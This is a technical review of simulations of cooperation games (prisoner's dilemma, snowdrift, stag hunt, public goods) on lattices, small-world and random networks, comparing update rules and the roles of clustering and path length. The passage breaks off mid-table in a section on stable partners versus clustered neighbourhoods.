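# Cooperation games on small-world and other non-lattice networks: what the early studies found and how far it generalises

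## The games, the networks and the rules for copying neighbours

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when each behaviour's success depends on what others do. Much of the field concerns cooperation. A cooperator gives something up to benefit another individual, while a defector takes the benefit and gives nothing back. If individuals copy whoever does well, or if success brings more offspring, defectors should take over. Yet cooperation is common among animals and people. One proposed explanation is that individuals interact with only a few neighbours, so cooperators who neighbour one another can prosper together.

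Researchers first tested this idea on square lattices, which are chessboard-like grids with one player on each square. Between about 1999 and 2006 they moved the same games onto networks with some random, long-distance links, and their results did not agree. Abramson and Kuperman found that a small amount of random rewiring could increase defection (*Social games in a social network*). Masuda and Aihara judged lightly rewired networks the best of those they tried, once they accounted for how fast cooperation spreads (*Spatial prisoner's dilemma optimally played in small-world networks*, 2003, posted online in 2024). Both studies used the same payoffs and nearly the same copying rule, but their networks differed in the number of neighbours each player had and in how the random links were made. Such differences matter a great deal, so the parts of these models need exact definitions.

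### Four games on one map

Four payoffs define a game between two players who each choose to cooperate or defect. They are conventionally called R (reward), S (sucker's payoff), T (temptation) and P (punishment). Each entry below is the payoff to the player on the left.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R | S |
| **Defect** | T | P |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. For example, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a player earns more by defecting whether the other player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), but two defectors earn only 1 each, while two cooperators earn 3 each.

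For most purposes only the relative sizes of the payoffs matter, so we can subtract P from all four and divide by R − P. This sets R = 1 and P = 0 and leaves only S and T free. The example above becomes S = −0.5, T = 2. Each game is then a point (S, T) on what is called the game plane. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, take S between −1 and 1 and T between 0 and 2, which gives four unit squares with a different type of game in each.

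| Game | S | T | Best reply | Outcome without a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Cooperate | Everyone cooperates |
| Snowdrift | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | Do the opposite | A stable mixture |
| Stag hunt | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | Do the same | All or nothing, depending on the start |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1 to 0 | 1 to 2 | Defect | Everyone defects |

The snowdrift game, which biologists also call Hawk-Dove, is named after two people stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift blocking the road. Each would rather let the other shovel, but someone who expects the other to do nothing does better by digging. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and one who doubts the other's commitment does better by hunting a hare alone. The harmony game contains no dilemma and is included mainly for completeness.

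Most early studies varied only one parameter, moving along a single line in this plane. A common line holds S at 0 and raises T from 1 to 2, following the boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. Another assumes that a cooperator bears a cost c to give its partner a benefit b. *Game theory and physics* (Hauert and Szabó, 2005) rescales that game to S = −r and T = 1 + r, where r = c/(b − c), which gives a line running diagonally into the prisoner's dilemma square. For the snowdrift game, a popular choice was S = 2 − T.

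### The population without a network

The standard of comparison is a well-mixed population, in which any player is equally likely to meet any other. György Szabó and Gábor Fáth's review *Evolutionary games on graphs* lists the other assumptions behind it. The population is very large, and everyone has the same payoffs and the same rule for changing strategy. Players also change strategy rarely compared with how often they play, so only their average success matters.

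Let x be the share of cooperators. With R = 1 and P = 0, a cooperator earns x + (1 − x)S on average and a defector earns xT. The replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, makes the share of cooperators grow in proportion to their advantage:

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(f_C - f_D), \qquad f_C - f_D = (1-x)\,S + x\,(1-T).$$

The advantage of cooperators, on the right, is a straight line in x. It starts at S, when cooperators are rare, and ends at 1 − T, when nearly everyone cooperates. The signs of those two numbers therefore settle the outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma both are negative and cooperators vanish. In harmony both are positive and they take over. In the other two games the line crosses zero, at

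$$x_e = \frac{S}{S+T-1}.$$

In the snowdrift game, cooperators do better than defectors when their share is below x_e and worse when it is above, so the population moves to x_e wherever it starts. With S = 0.4 and T = 1.6, it settles at 40% cooperators. In the stag hunt, cooperators do worse below x_e and better above it, so x_e is unstable. With S = −0.2 and T = 0.6, x_e is one third. A population that starts with a larger share of cooperators ends in full cooperation, and one that starts with a smaller share ends in full defection.

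### Nowak and May's lattice

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May showed that placing players on a lattice can keep defectors from taking over in the prisoner's dilemma, or at least in borderline versions of it. The outline of a 1994 lecture by May, in *Necessity and Chance*, sets out the rules. Each site of a square lattice holds a player who always cooperates or always defects. Every player plays its eight surrounding neighbours and itself (which makes sense if a "player" is a group holding territory) and adds up the payoffs. The highest scorer among the nine then takes the site for the next round. The payoffs are R = 1, T = b and S = P = 0, with b above 1. The rules are deterministic, and players have no memory of earlier rounds.

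A well-mixed population with these payoffs ends in full defection for every b above 1. On the lattice, cooperators survive in clusters. Large blocks of defectors shrink when b is below 1.8, and clusters of cooperators cannot grow when b is above 2. Between these values, each strategy can invade the other, the pattern shifts chaotically, and the share of cooperators stays near 0.318 from almost any starting arrangement.

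Counting squares gives both thresholds. A defector at the corner of a large square block of defectors touches five cooperators and scores 5b. A cooperator one row further out, with no defector in reach, scores 9, so the defectors gain ground at the corner only if b is above 1.8. A cooperator in a two-by-two block of cooperators scores 4, and the best-placed defector beside the block touches two cooperators and scores 2b, so the block grows only if b is below 2. Cooperators survive because those inside a cluster earn enough from one another to be worth copying at its border.

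May already expected real spatial arrangements to be irregular. He and Nowak scattered the sites at random, let chance decide some of the contests, and still found cooperators and defectors coexisting. But in those arrangements each player met only the players within a set distance, so every link was short.

### What lattices leave out

Chains of acquaintance between people are far shorter than the paths between players on a square lattice. In *Models of the Small World*, Newman describes how the psychologist Stanley Milgram, in the 1960s, asked people in Nebraska to get letters to a stockbroker in Boston by passing them only between people on first-name terms. The letters that arrived had taken about six steps. The experiment was crude, as Newman points out, but later work supported its general result. On a square lattice whose edges wrap around, a million players with eight neighbours each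 are about 333 steps apart on average. If the same players had eight random acquaintances each, they would be about seven steps apart.

Purely random networks also misrepresent acquaintance, because two friends of one person are often friends with each other, and random links produce hardly any such triangles. Abramson and Kuperman said they left the older models behind because social situations seldom resemble either a regular lattice or a population in which everyone meets everyone.

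The comparison uses three quantities. A player's degree, k, is its number of neighbours. The path length, L, is the number of links on the shortest route between two players, averaged over all pairs. The clustering coefficient, C, is the probability that two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other.

Clustering on a regular network is a matter of counting pairs. On a ring where each player has degree 4 (two neighbours on each side), the four neighbours form six pairs and three of those pairs are adjacent, so C = 1/2. In general a ring of degree k has

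$$C = \frac{3(k-2)}{4(k-1)},$$

which gives 9/14, or about 0.64, for degree 8. On a square lattice of degree 4, no two of a player's neighbours touch and C is exactly 0. If the diagonal neighbours count as well, the degree is 8, the neighbours form 28 pairs, 12 of them are adjacent, and C = 3/7, about 0.43. "The square lattice" is therefore two quite different networks as far as clustering goes, and a study's choice between them can decide what it finds.

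Real networks tend to have both short paths and many triangles. In a network of 225,226 film actors, linked if they had appeared in a film together, Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz measured an average path length of 3.65 and a clustering coefficient of 0.79. A random network of the same size and average degree would have a clustering coefficient of 0.00027.

### Building the networks

In 1998 Watts and Strogatz published a recipe that produces both properties:

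1. Place N players on a ring and link each to its k nearest neighbours, k/2 on either side.
2. Start with one player and its link to the nearest neighbour clockwise. With probability p, detach the far end of that link and attach it to a player drawn at random from the whole ring, avoiding duplicate links and links from a player to itself. Otherwise leave the link alone.
3. Move clockwise and do the same for every player in turn, until the lap is complete.
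4. Make another lap for the links to second-nearest neighbours, and so on, until every original link has had its one chance of moving. This takes k/2 laps.

At p = 0 the ring is untouched, and at p = 1 every link has moved. As p increases from 0, clustering falls much more slowly than path length. A single shortcut shortens the routes between everyone in two distant neighbourhoods, but moving the link breaks only a few triangles. According to Newman, about five and a half shortcuts halve the path length on a large ring. Barrat and Weigt showed that clustering is close to its value on the ring multiplied by (1 − p)³, a formula that Newman gives in a later review, *The structure and function of complex networks*. The factor is cubed because a triangle survives only if all three of its links stay in place.

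The table shows both effects for 1,000 players with an average degree of 10. The path lengths come from Watts and Strogatz's simulations, and the clustering values are calculated from the formulas.

| Network | Path length | Clustering coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, p = 0 | 50 | 0.67 |
| Rewired, p = 1/64 | 7.4 | 0.64 |
| Rewired, p = 1/4 | 3.6 | 0.28 |
| Random graph | 3.2 | 0.01 |

Rewiring one link in 64 removes most of the distance between nodes but keeps nearly all of the triangles. A network with such short distances and so many triangles is called a small-world network. The textbook *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) places small-world networks at p between roughly 0.01 and 0.1, though the lower end depends on size, because a larger ring contains more shortcuts at the same p.

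Newman and Watts later proposed a variant that keeps every link of the ring and adds shortcuts. It is easier to analyse because all players stay connected, whereas rewiring can cut a group off from the rest and make the average path length infinite. For small p the two constructions have almost the same clustering and path length, but the variant's average degree rises with p.

The simplest network with no built-in geometry is the Erdős–Rényi random graph, in which links join pairs of players chosen at random. Its path length grows only with the logarithm of N, and its clustering coefficient is the average degree divided by N, which is close to zero when N is large. The number of neighbours varies randomly between players. It also varies on a Watts–Strogatz network, unless the researcher moves links without changing any player's degree, as Masuda and Aihara did.

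A random regular graph removes that variation. Its links are random, but every player has the same degree, and in a large population the links around any one player look like a branching tree, without triangles. It is a useful control because having only eight partners, and keeping the same eight, may change how cooperators fare whether or not those partners are linked to each other. Roca and colleagues therefore compare each lattice with a random regular graph of the same degree as well as with the well-mixed population. Only a difference between the lattice and the random regular graph counts as an effect of spatial arrangement.

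### Counting payoffs and copying neighbours

In each round, every player plays a game with each of its neighbours. A player's accumulated payoff is the sum of its earnings from those games, and its averaged payoff is that sum divided by the number of games. When all players have the same number of neighbours, using one or the other only changes the scale of the payoffs, but when the number varies, the choice can change who gets copied.

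The update rule then determines how a player revises its strategy. Here π_i is the payoff of player i, and k_i is its degree. Most studies use one of four rules.

*Imitate the best neighbour*, or unconditional imitation, is Nowak and May's rule. The player adopts the strategy of whichever neighbour has the highest payoff, provided that payoff is higher than its own:

$$s_i(t+1) = s_j(t), \qquad j = \arg\max_{m \,\in\, \{i\} \cup N_i} \pi_m(t),$$

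where s is a strategy and N_i the set of i's neighbours. Apart from ties, nothing is left to chance.

Under the *replicator rule*, also called proportional imitation, the player picks one neighbour j at random. If j has earned more, the player copies j with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\pi_j - \pi_i}{\Phi}, \qquad \Phi = \max(k_i,k_j)\,[\max(1,T) - \min(0,S)],$$

and if j has earned the same or less, nothing happens. The constant Φ is the largest payoff gap possible and keeps the probability at or below 1. In a large well-mixed population this rule reproduces the replicator equation.

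The *Fermi rule* also starts with one random neighbour, but the player may copy a neighbour who has done worse:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp[-\beta(\pi_j - \pi_i)]}.$$

β is the intensity of selection. When β is very large, the player nearly always copies a better-off neighbour and almost never a worse-off one. When β = 0, the player copies the neighbour with probability 1/2, whatever their payoffs. Weak selection means that β is just above 0. Physicists often write the rule in terms of the noise, K = 1/β.

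With the *Moran rule* the player looks at all its neighbours and itself, and copies one of them with probability proportional to payoff:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\pi_j - \Psi}{\sum_{m \,\in\, \{i\} \cup N_i} (\pi_m - \Psi)}.$$

The constant Ψ is zero when S is zero or positive. When S is negative, Ψ equals S times the highest degree among the player and its neighbours, which prevents negative probabilities. Masuda and Aihara tested a variant of this rule that first raises each payoff to a power m. At m = 1 this variant is the Moran rule, and as m grows it approaches imitation of the best.

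A small case shows how far apart these rules are. Suppose every player has degree 4, with S = 0 and T = 1.5. A cooperator has earned 2. Two of its neighbours are cooperators who earned 4 and 1, and the other two are defectors who earned 3 and 1.5. The chance that this player defects in the next round is:

| Rule | Chance of turning to defection |
|---|---|
| Imitate the best neighbour | 0 |
| Replicator | 4% |
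| Fermi, β = 1 | 28% |
| Moran | 39% |

Even with the noise removed from the Fermi rule (β = 10), this player still has a 25% chance of switching to defection, because it looks at one random neighbour and may pick the successful defector instead of the cooperator with the highest payoff. Under imitation of the best, that one cooperator is enough to keep the player cooperating. This favours clusters of cooperators, and Nowak and May's result depends on it.

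Some studies use best response instead of copying. The player works out which strategy would give it the highest payoff against its neighbours' current strategies, and may switch to it even if no neighbour is using it. Studies also differ in whether players revise their strategies all at once (synchronous updating) or one by one (asynchronous updating).

In a well-mixed population, the choice among these rules may hardly matter, since it does not generally change where the population ends up. In a structured population the choice is crucial, according to Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) in *Evolutionary game theory*. They add that setting P to 0 is harmless under most of these rules when all players have the same number of neighbours. When the number varies, adding a constant to every payoff gives more to players with more neighbours, so two games at the same point on the game plane can have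 different outcomes.

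## The first small-world simulations: how much cooperation, and how fast

Duncan Watts, in *Small Worlds* (1999; paperback 2003), was among the first to run cooperation games on rewired rings. Unlike Nowak and May's players, his react to what their neighbours did in the previous round. Some follow a version of Tit-for-Tat, the strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. Others follow Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, repeating a move that did well and changing one that did not. Watts mixed these players with defectors.

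Tit-for-Tat needs adapting when a player has several neighbours, because those neighbours may have made different moves. *Reciprocity in evolving social networks* (Jun and Sethi, 2008) describes Watts's solution. Each player has a fixed threshold, called its hardness, and cooperates only if the share of its neighbours who cooperated last time exceeds it. In Jun and Sethi's own version, a player with k neighbours, m of whom cooperated, cooperates if its hardness is below (m + 1)/(k + 2). A player with eight neighbours and a hardness of 0.45 therefore cooperates only if at least four of them cooperated last time.

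According to Masuda and Aihara, Watts found that the reciprocating strategies survived only where clustering was high enough, so on a rewired ring they die out above a critical rewiring probability. Watts also measured how long the population took to settle and related that time to the path length. Later simulations repeatedly measured the same two quantities, the final share of cooperators and the time taken to reach it.

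Jun and Sethi let hardness evolve. A player's hardness falls when the cooperators around it earn more than the defectors, and rises otherwise. Each cooperator gives up 1 unit of payoff to produce a benefit of 4.91, which its neighbours share equally. With 1,000 players and an average of eight neighbours, about 69% of the population cooperated in the long run. When Jun and Sethi varied the structure of the network, cooperation rose and fell with the clustering coefficient. They conclude that high clustering and short paths both favour cooperation, but only the conclusion about clustering comes from the simulations. Their method of building networks changes clustering and path length together, as they acknowledge, so the case for short paths rests on their expectation that cooperation will spread faster from an established cluster when paths are short.

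The number of neighbours had a much larger effect. Cooperation rose from 7.5% at degree 4 to 99.9% at around degree 34, then fell to almost nothing at higher degrees. Jun and Sethi argue that extra neighbours make the network more clustered, but also make it more likely that any group of cooperators contains a defector who earns a very high payoff from them. Beyond a certain number of neighbours, clustering hardly increases and the second effect dominates.

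### More defectors on lightly rewired rings

Abramson and Kuperman returned to players without memory, like Nowak and May's. They placed 1,000 players on a ring, rewired it by the Watts–Strogatz method and discarded any network that had become disconnected. About half the players, chosen at random, began as cooperators. The payoffs were again R = 1 and S = P = 0, and players imitated their highest-scoring neighbour. Such a population can settle into a fixed pattern, so after every round they reversed the strategy of one randomly chosen player. They ran each setting ten times, with a new network and starting arrangement each time, and averaged the share of defectors over the later rounds.

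Defection grew with the temptation T on every network. With four neighbours per player and T near 1.2, it also depended on the amount of rewiring. Defectors made up about 20% of the population on the more regular and the more random networks, but nearly 40% when the rewiring probability p was about 0.1. Clustering, calculated by formula, is 0.5 on the ring, about 0.36 at p = 0.1 and almost zero at p = 1. So cooperation was about equally common at the highest and lowest clustering, and least common in between. This is hard to reconcile with Watts's result that cooperation needs high clustering.

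The pattern also changed with the number of neighbours. These are the results at T = 1.2:

| Average degree | Defectors on lightly rewired networks |
|---|---|
| 4 | A high peak, nearly 40% against about 20% |
| 6 | A slight dip |
| 8 | A small peak |
| 10 or more | Neither; the share changes steadily with p |

Abramson and Kuperman offer a conjecture about the cause. With four neighbours, cooperators survive in small, compact groups. A few long links scatter a group's members across the ring, where each faces more defectors, so fewer groups survive. With many long links, the scattered cooperators start to reconnect and defection declines. When players have more than four neighbours, a defector at the edge of a group can exploit players further inside it, and only large groups survive. Long links may then help by joining distant groups.

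This fits the peak at degree 4, but they say it leaves the dip at degree 6 unexplained. The dip is not typical of degree 6, since they also found a peak there at other values of T.

The choice of T = 1.2 may be responsible for the dip. With S = P = 0, a cooperator's payoff is the number n of its cooperating neighbours, and a defector's is T times the number m of its cooperating neighbours. Players only compare payoffs, so the outcome can change only where T passes a fraction n/m. If everyone has four neighbours, no such fraction lies between 1 and 4/3, so any T in that range gives the same result as 1.2. But if everyone has six, T = 1.2 is exactly 6/5. A cooperator surrounded by six cooperators then ties with a defector who is exploiting five, and a player who sees both picks one at random to copy. The cooperator would have the higher payoff if T were slightly lower, and the defector would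 if T were slightly higher. Running the simulation at 1.19 and 1.21 would show whether the dip depends on this tie.

Abramson and Kuperman also counted the players who changed strategy in each round. That number rose steadily with rewiring for every degree and temptation they tried. So although the ring and the random network have similar shares of defectors at degree 4, more players switch strategy in each round on the random network.

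### Collapses around one influential player

In Watts–Strogatz networks, no player has far more influence than the rest. Kim, Trusina and colleagues added such a player in *Dynamic instabilities induced by asymmetric influence* (2002). They used a square lattice of 32 × 32 players with eight neighbours each, and up to one shortcut for every ten players. The influential player also had one-way links to about 200 others, a fifth of the population. These followers counted it among their neighbours and could copy it, but they did not influence it. As in the other studies, S and P were 0 and players imitated the best. Kim and colleagues averaged payoffs over neighbours and occasionally gave a player a random strategy.

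At T = 1.3, about 76% of the population cooperated on average. This share barely changed without the influential player, but when that player was present, cooperation collapsed suddenly after long quiet periods and recovered more slowly each time.

A collapse starts when the influential player defects and earns more than any cooperator, whose average payoff cannot exceed 1 per game. If five of the defector's eight neighbours cooperate, it averages 5 × 1.3/8, or 0.81, and a well-placed cooperator does better. If seven cooperate, it averages 1.14, and its followers all over the lattice defect in the next round. Their neighbours then begin to copy them. The influential player's own neighbours also defect, so its high payoff disappears. Cooperation returns to its usual level exponentially, with a time constant of about 4.4 rounds.

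Shortcuts made collapses more frequent. The waiting times between collapses followed a mixture of two exponential distributions, one for quick repeats after about 8 rounds and one for much longer waits. The longer waits had a time constant of 1,945 rounds on the plain lattice and 993 with one shortcut per ten players.

The effect of shortcuts on the recovery is less clear. In their text, Kim and colleagues report that shortcuts slowed it at T = 1.3 and sped it up at T = 1.45, where only about 60% of players cooperate. They reason that when cooperators are plentiful, a new link is more likely to expose a cooperator to a defector. But their caption to the graph of these results swaps the two temptations. Either way, shortcuts slowed the return to cooperation in one of the two games, so shorter paths do not speed up every kind of change.

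The collapses in cooperation continued when Kim and colleagues made the influential player defect permanently. They were rarer and milder when players updated in random order. The collapses required a player whom many others copy and whose payoff does not depend on them. Shortcuts were not the cause, since the collapses also occurred on the plain lattice.

### Clustering sets the level, path length the speed

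Masuda and Aihara simplified Abramson and Kuperman's design by keeping every player at exactly eight neighbours and, in most runs, leaving out random changes of strategy. They used 3,600 players and rewired two starting networks, a ring and a 60 × 60 lattice. To map the effect of temptation, they started with 98% cooperators and recorded where the population settled.

They found three ranges:

- When T is below about 1.3, nearly everyone cooperates, however much of the network is random.
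- When T is between about 1.3 and 2.3, the outcome depends heavily on rewiring, and more clustered networks keep more cooperators.
- When T is higher still, cooperators die out on every network.

The exact boundaries differ a little between the ring and the lattice, and rewiring moves them towards lower temptations.

Masuda and Aihara then followed the population round by round in one game from each range. At T = 1.1, a population that started with only 10% cooperators reached full cooperation, and at T = 3, one that started with 99.5% cooperators reached full defection. At T = 1.7, starting from 50%, cooperation first fell sharply as defectors exploited the isolated cooperators, then recovered as the surviving clusters grew. In all three games, the population settled faster on networks with more rewiring.

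A calculation for the unrewired ring shows why distance matters so much. Suppose T = 1.7 and a block of nine cooperators is surrounded by defectors. The defector just outside the block has four cooperating neighbours and scores 6.8. The innermost cooperator it can see has seven cooperating neighbours and scores 7, so the defector switches to cooperation. The next defector along sees no cooperator with a score above 6, so it does not switch. The block therefore grows by one player at each end per round. Masuda and Aihara tried a start like this, with 1% of the ring in four blocks of nine. If the blocks are evenly spaced, they need about 450 rounds to meet.

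Random links remove most of that distance. Two players on this ring are about 225 links apart on average, compared with only about four in a random network of the same size and degree. On the lattice the average starts at about 20, so random links can shorten it less. As this would suggest, Masuda and Aihara found that rewiring made a bigger difference to speed on the ring.

The same links weaken the blocks. If one of that border defector's links now leads to a cooperator in a distant block, the defector exploits five cooperators instead of four and scores 8.5, while a cooperator whose eight neighbours all cooperate scores 8. Players near the border who see both will copy the defector. So at T = 1.7 random links speed up the spread of cooperation but leave fewer cooperators at the end.

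Short paths speed up the spread of the winning strategy, whether it is cooperation or defection. Masuda and Aihara compare the process to an epidemic in which one strategy infects the whole population. Cooperation spreads this way at T = 1.1 and defection at T = 3.

The results held when players made some mistakes in copying, but with more mistakes, cooperation required a lower temptation to defect and the population took longer to settle.

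Masuda and Aihara's results conflict with Abramson and Kuperman's less than they first appear to. Abramson and Kuperman compared networks with different numbers of neighbours per player at a temptation of T = 1.2. With eight neighbours, Masuda and Aihara found that rewiring made almost no difference around that temptation, and Abramson and Kuperman found only a small peak of defectors. Their large peak was with four neighbours, which Masuda and Aihara did not try.

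Masuda and Aihara found that cooperation declined as rewiring increased, while Abramson and Kuperman found that it fell and then recovered. Apart from the number of neighbours, the recovery might depend on the random flips or on the unequal degrees that ordinary rewiring produces.

### Are small worlds optimal?

Masuda and Aihara call the small world the optimal structure once speed is taken into account. In their conclusions they set out what they mean by a good outcome. The best is to reach a state with many cooperators quickly, and the next best is to reach one slowly. The worst is to reach a state with many defectors quickly, and reaching one slowly is slightly better. Applying this ranking to their own three ranges gives a different winner in each:

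| Temptation | Final state | Best network under their ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.3 | Nearly all cooperate on every network | The most random, because it is fastest |
| About 1.3 to 2.3 | More cooperators with less rewiring | Small world or ring |
| Above about 2.3 | All defect on every network | The ring, because it is slowest |

The small world could rank first only in the middle range, where the ring ends with more cooperators but the small world gets close to that level much sooner. Masuda and Aihara state that no network combined high speed with as many cooperators as the ring. Their ranking puts many cooperators ahead of few and fast ahead of slow, but it gives no rate for trading one against the other, so it cannot settle which network is better. The small world ranks first only if "slightly fewer" cooperators still counts as "many".

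Which network produces more cooperation also depends on how long the population lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ring reaches 95% cooperators after 400 rounds and the small world reaches 90% after 40. If we count only the cooperation after those points, the small world has the higher total until about round 6,900, and the ring leads from then on. Masuda and Aihara use the term "quasi-optimal" in their conclusions, which is closer to what they found than "optimal".

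They also suggest that their results may explain why real networks organise themselves into small worlds. The simulations give little support to this, because players don't form or drop links in response to payoffs, and networks don't compete with each other. Even if small worlds were best for cooperation, some further process would have to lead populations towards them.

### Later simulations on the same networks

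In *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks*, Cameron and Cintrón-Arias (2012) ran an experiment much like the one in which defectors reached a high peak. They also put 1,000 players with an average of four neighbours on a ring and rewired it with p = 0.1 and p = 1. A cooperator gives up 0.3 to give each neighbour 1.8, which corresponds to T = 1.2 and S = −0.2 on the game plane. The temptation is the same as before, but a cooperator now loses something when it meets a defector.

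The main difference is how players copy each other. Under their rule, known as death-birth updating, one random player at a time gives up its strategy and copies a neighbour's. The chance of copying each neighbour is proportional to that neighbour's fitness, which in these runs was a fixed amount plus half its payoff. A player can therefore copy a neighbour that doesn't have the highest payoff, which cannot happen under imitation of the best.

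After a million such steps, or about a thousand per player, the median share of cooperators across 100 runs per network was 79% on the ring, 68% on the small world (p = 0.1) and 66% on the random network (p = 1). Most of the drop had already happened at p = 0.1, and there was no sign of a recovery on the random network. The lowest result on the ring, 70.4%, was higher than three quarters of those on the small world.

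A larger gap appears in a public goods game, in which players contribute to groups instead of playing in pairs. Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026), in *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, again used 1,000 players with an average of four neighbours. Every player forms a group with its neighbours and also belongs to the groups that its neighbours form. A cooperator contributes 1 unit to each of its groups. The game multiplies each group's contributions by a factor r and divides the result equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. In a group of five, a contributor gets back r/5 of each unit it contributes, so contributing is a loss whenever r is below 5.

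Players followed the replicator rule (proportional imitation). Manfredi and colleagues compared the ring with a small world at p = 0.05, and averaged 300 runs for each value of r:

| r | Cooperators on the ring | Cooperators on the small world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 69.5% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 98.1% | 91.6% |
| 5 | 97.6% | 99.0% |

At r = 3, rewiring one link in twenty removes nearly all cooperation. Manfredi and colleagues attribute this to cooperators forming less compact clusters, which defectors can invade more easily. The small-world network sustains more cooperation than the lattice only at r = 5, where there is no longer a dilemma because contributors get back at least what they put in.

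The ring falls short of full cooperation because of isolated defectors. A lone defector among cooperators belongs to five groups with four contributors each, and earns 4r. The most successful cooperator it can copy earns 4.4r − 5, which is less unless r is above 12.5, so below that value the defector never switches.

In further runs, Manfredi and colleagues also made players tend towards whatever most of their neighbours were doing. The gap at r = 3 remained: when the weight on conformity varied evenly across the population, 87% cooperated on the ring and nobody did on the small world. When conformity mattered far more than payoff for most players, 100% cooperated on the ring and 3% on the small world.

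Three of these experiments used 1,000 players with an average degree of 4, so their results can be compared. Each figure is the percentage of cooperators.

| Game and copying rule | Ring | Small world | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, T = 1.2, S = 0, imitate the best | about 80 | about 60 | about 80 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, T = 1.2, S = −0.2, death-birth | 79 | 68 | 66 |
| Public goods, r = 3, proportional imitation | 70 | 1 | not tested |

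The small world has fewer cooperators than the ring in every row, although the size of the loss varies greatly. On the random network, cooperation recovers in one prisoner's dilemma but not in the other. The two games differ in both S and the copying rule, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference removes the recovery.

Stopping a simulation early can distort comparisons like these, because cooperation may not have had time to spread on slower networks. Santos and colleagues reported in 2008 that cooperation in public goods games needed a larger r on a ring than on a network with a few very well-connected players. When Manfredi and colleagues allowed up to ten million generations, the difference largely disappeared. At r = 3, cooperation averaged about 70% on both networks.

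Whether the ring is best depends on the copying rule. In *Social dilemmas, network reciprocity, and small-world property*, Pereira, Ferreira and colleagues (2024) used the noisy Fermi rule, with β = 1, to simulate the prisoner's dilemma on rings of up to a million players, with p = 0, 0.1 and 1. Light rewiring increased cooperation when T was close to 1. More rewiring also widened the range of temptations at which cooperators and defectors could coexist.

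Pereira and colleagues also compared players with four neighbours and players with sixteen. On an unrewired ring, increasing the number of neighbours from four to sixteen raises the clustering coefficient from 0.5 to 0.7. Cooperators still fared worse with sixteen neighbours, and on the rewired networks full cooperation broke down at a lower temptation, so clustering alone does not decide the level of cooperation. The result does not rule out a benefit from triangles, because a player with sixteen partners is also closer to the conditions of a well-mixed population, where cooperators die out.

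## How triangles in the network protect cooperators

In most of these experiments the ring kept more cooperators than the rewired networks, and the usual explanation is that the ring has more triangles. When a defector on a clustered network copies a cooperating neighbour, the new cooperator is already linked to some of that neighbour's other neighbours, who probably cooperate too. According to Roca and colleagues, the crucial role of clustering is that each new cooperator starts out with several cooperating partners, so the process can repeat.

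### A border on the ring

Take a ring on which every player has four neighbours, two on each side. Players accumulate payoffs and imitate the best neighbour, with R = 1 and S = P = 0. For each cooperating neighbour, a cooperator earns 1 and a defector earns T. Everyone to the left of a certain point cooperates and everyone to the right defects, which gives these payoffs near the border:

| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff |
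|---|---|---|
| Third cooperator from the border | 4 | 4 |
| Second cooperator | 3 | 3 |
| Border cooperator | 2 | 2 |
| Border defector | 2 | 2T |
| Second defector | 1 | T |
| Third defector | 0 | 0 |

The border defector earns 2T and is linked to the two nearest cooperators, the better of which earns 3. It therefore switches to cooperation if T is below 3/2. The second defector doesn't switch yet, because its only cooperating neighbour earns 2, which is less than the 2T earned by the border defector beside it. So the border moves by one player, and because the new border has the same layout as the old one, it moves again in the next round.

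The two cooperators nearest the border can both see the border defector, with its 2T, and also a cooperator who earns 4. They keep cooperating as long as 2T is less than 4. There are therefore three outcomes:

- When T is below 3/2, cooperators gain one player per round.
- When T is between 3/2 and 2, nothing moves.
- When T is above 2, cooperators lose two players per round.

Triangles help cooperation spread in two ways. First, a new cooperator has two cooperating neighbours from the start, because it is linked to both the player it copied and the old border cooperator, who are also linked to each other. Second, the next defector in line is linked to both the new cooperator and the old border cooperator, who now earns 3. Without the link to the old border cooperator, the defector could compare itself with only the new one.

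### The same border without triangles

Now suppose the network branches like a tree, as a large random regular graph does around almost every player, and each player again has four neighbours. Everyone on one side of a particular link cooperates, and everyone on the other side defects.

The cooperator at the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The defector across the link has one and earns T, so it switches to cooperation whenever T is below 3, a much easier condition to meet than the one on the ring. But the new cooperator has only one cooperating neighbour, the player it just copied, and earns 1. Each of the three defectors beyond it also has one cooperating neighbour and earns T. None of these defectors has a neighbour who earns more, so the advance stops after one step, however close T is to 1.

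The cooperators don't lose ground either. The new cooperator can see the player it copied, who now has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4, so it keeps cooperating unless T is above 4. On the ring, cooperators start to lose ground at T = 2, because a border defector exploits two cooperators. The triangles that let cooperation spread when the temptation is low also expose cooperators when it is high.

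Loops of four players can protect cooperators as triangles do. The square lattice of degree 4 has no triangles, yet a straight border of cooperators advances whenever T is below 3. Each border defector touches one cooperator, who earns 3, and all the defectors along the border switch together. Each new cooperator then has three cooperating neighbours (one behind it and one on either side), so the next row of defectors is in the same position. The clustering coefficient counts only triangles, so it does not measure this effect.

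### Stable partners or clustered neighbourhoods?

A lattice differs from a well-mixed population both in its loops and in keeping players with the same partners. In *The Role of Social Structure in the Maintenance of Cooperative Regimes*, Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod (2001) tried to find out which of these differences sustains cooperation.

Cohen and colleagues simulated 256 players in four-move prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A strategy consisted of the probabilities of cooperating on the first move, after the partner had cooperated, and after the partner had defected. At the end of each period, players copied the partner with the highest average score per move, if that score was higher than their own. One comparison in ten went wrong, and copying introduced further errors. They ran 30 populations for 2,500 periods under each arrangement of partners and averaged the scores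 over the last 1,000 periods. Constant mutual cooperation would score 3 and constant mutual defection 1.

| Partners | Average score | Time cooperation stayed high, once reached |
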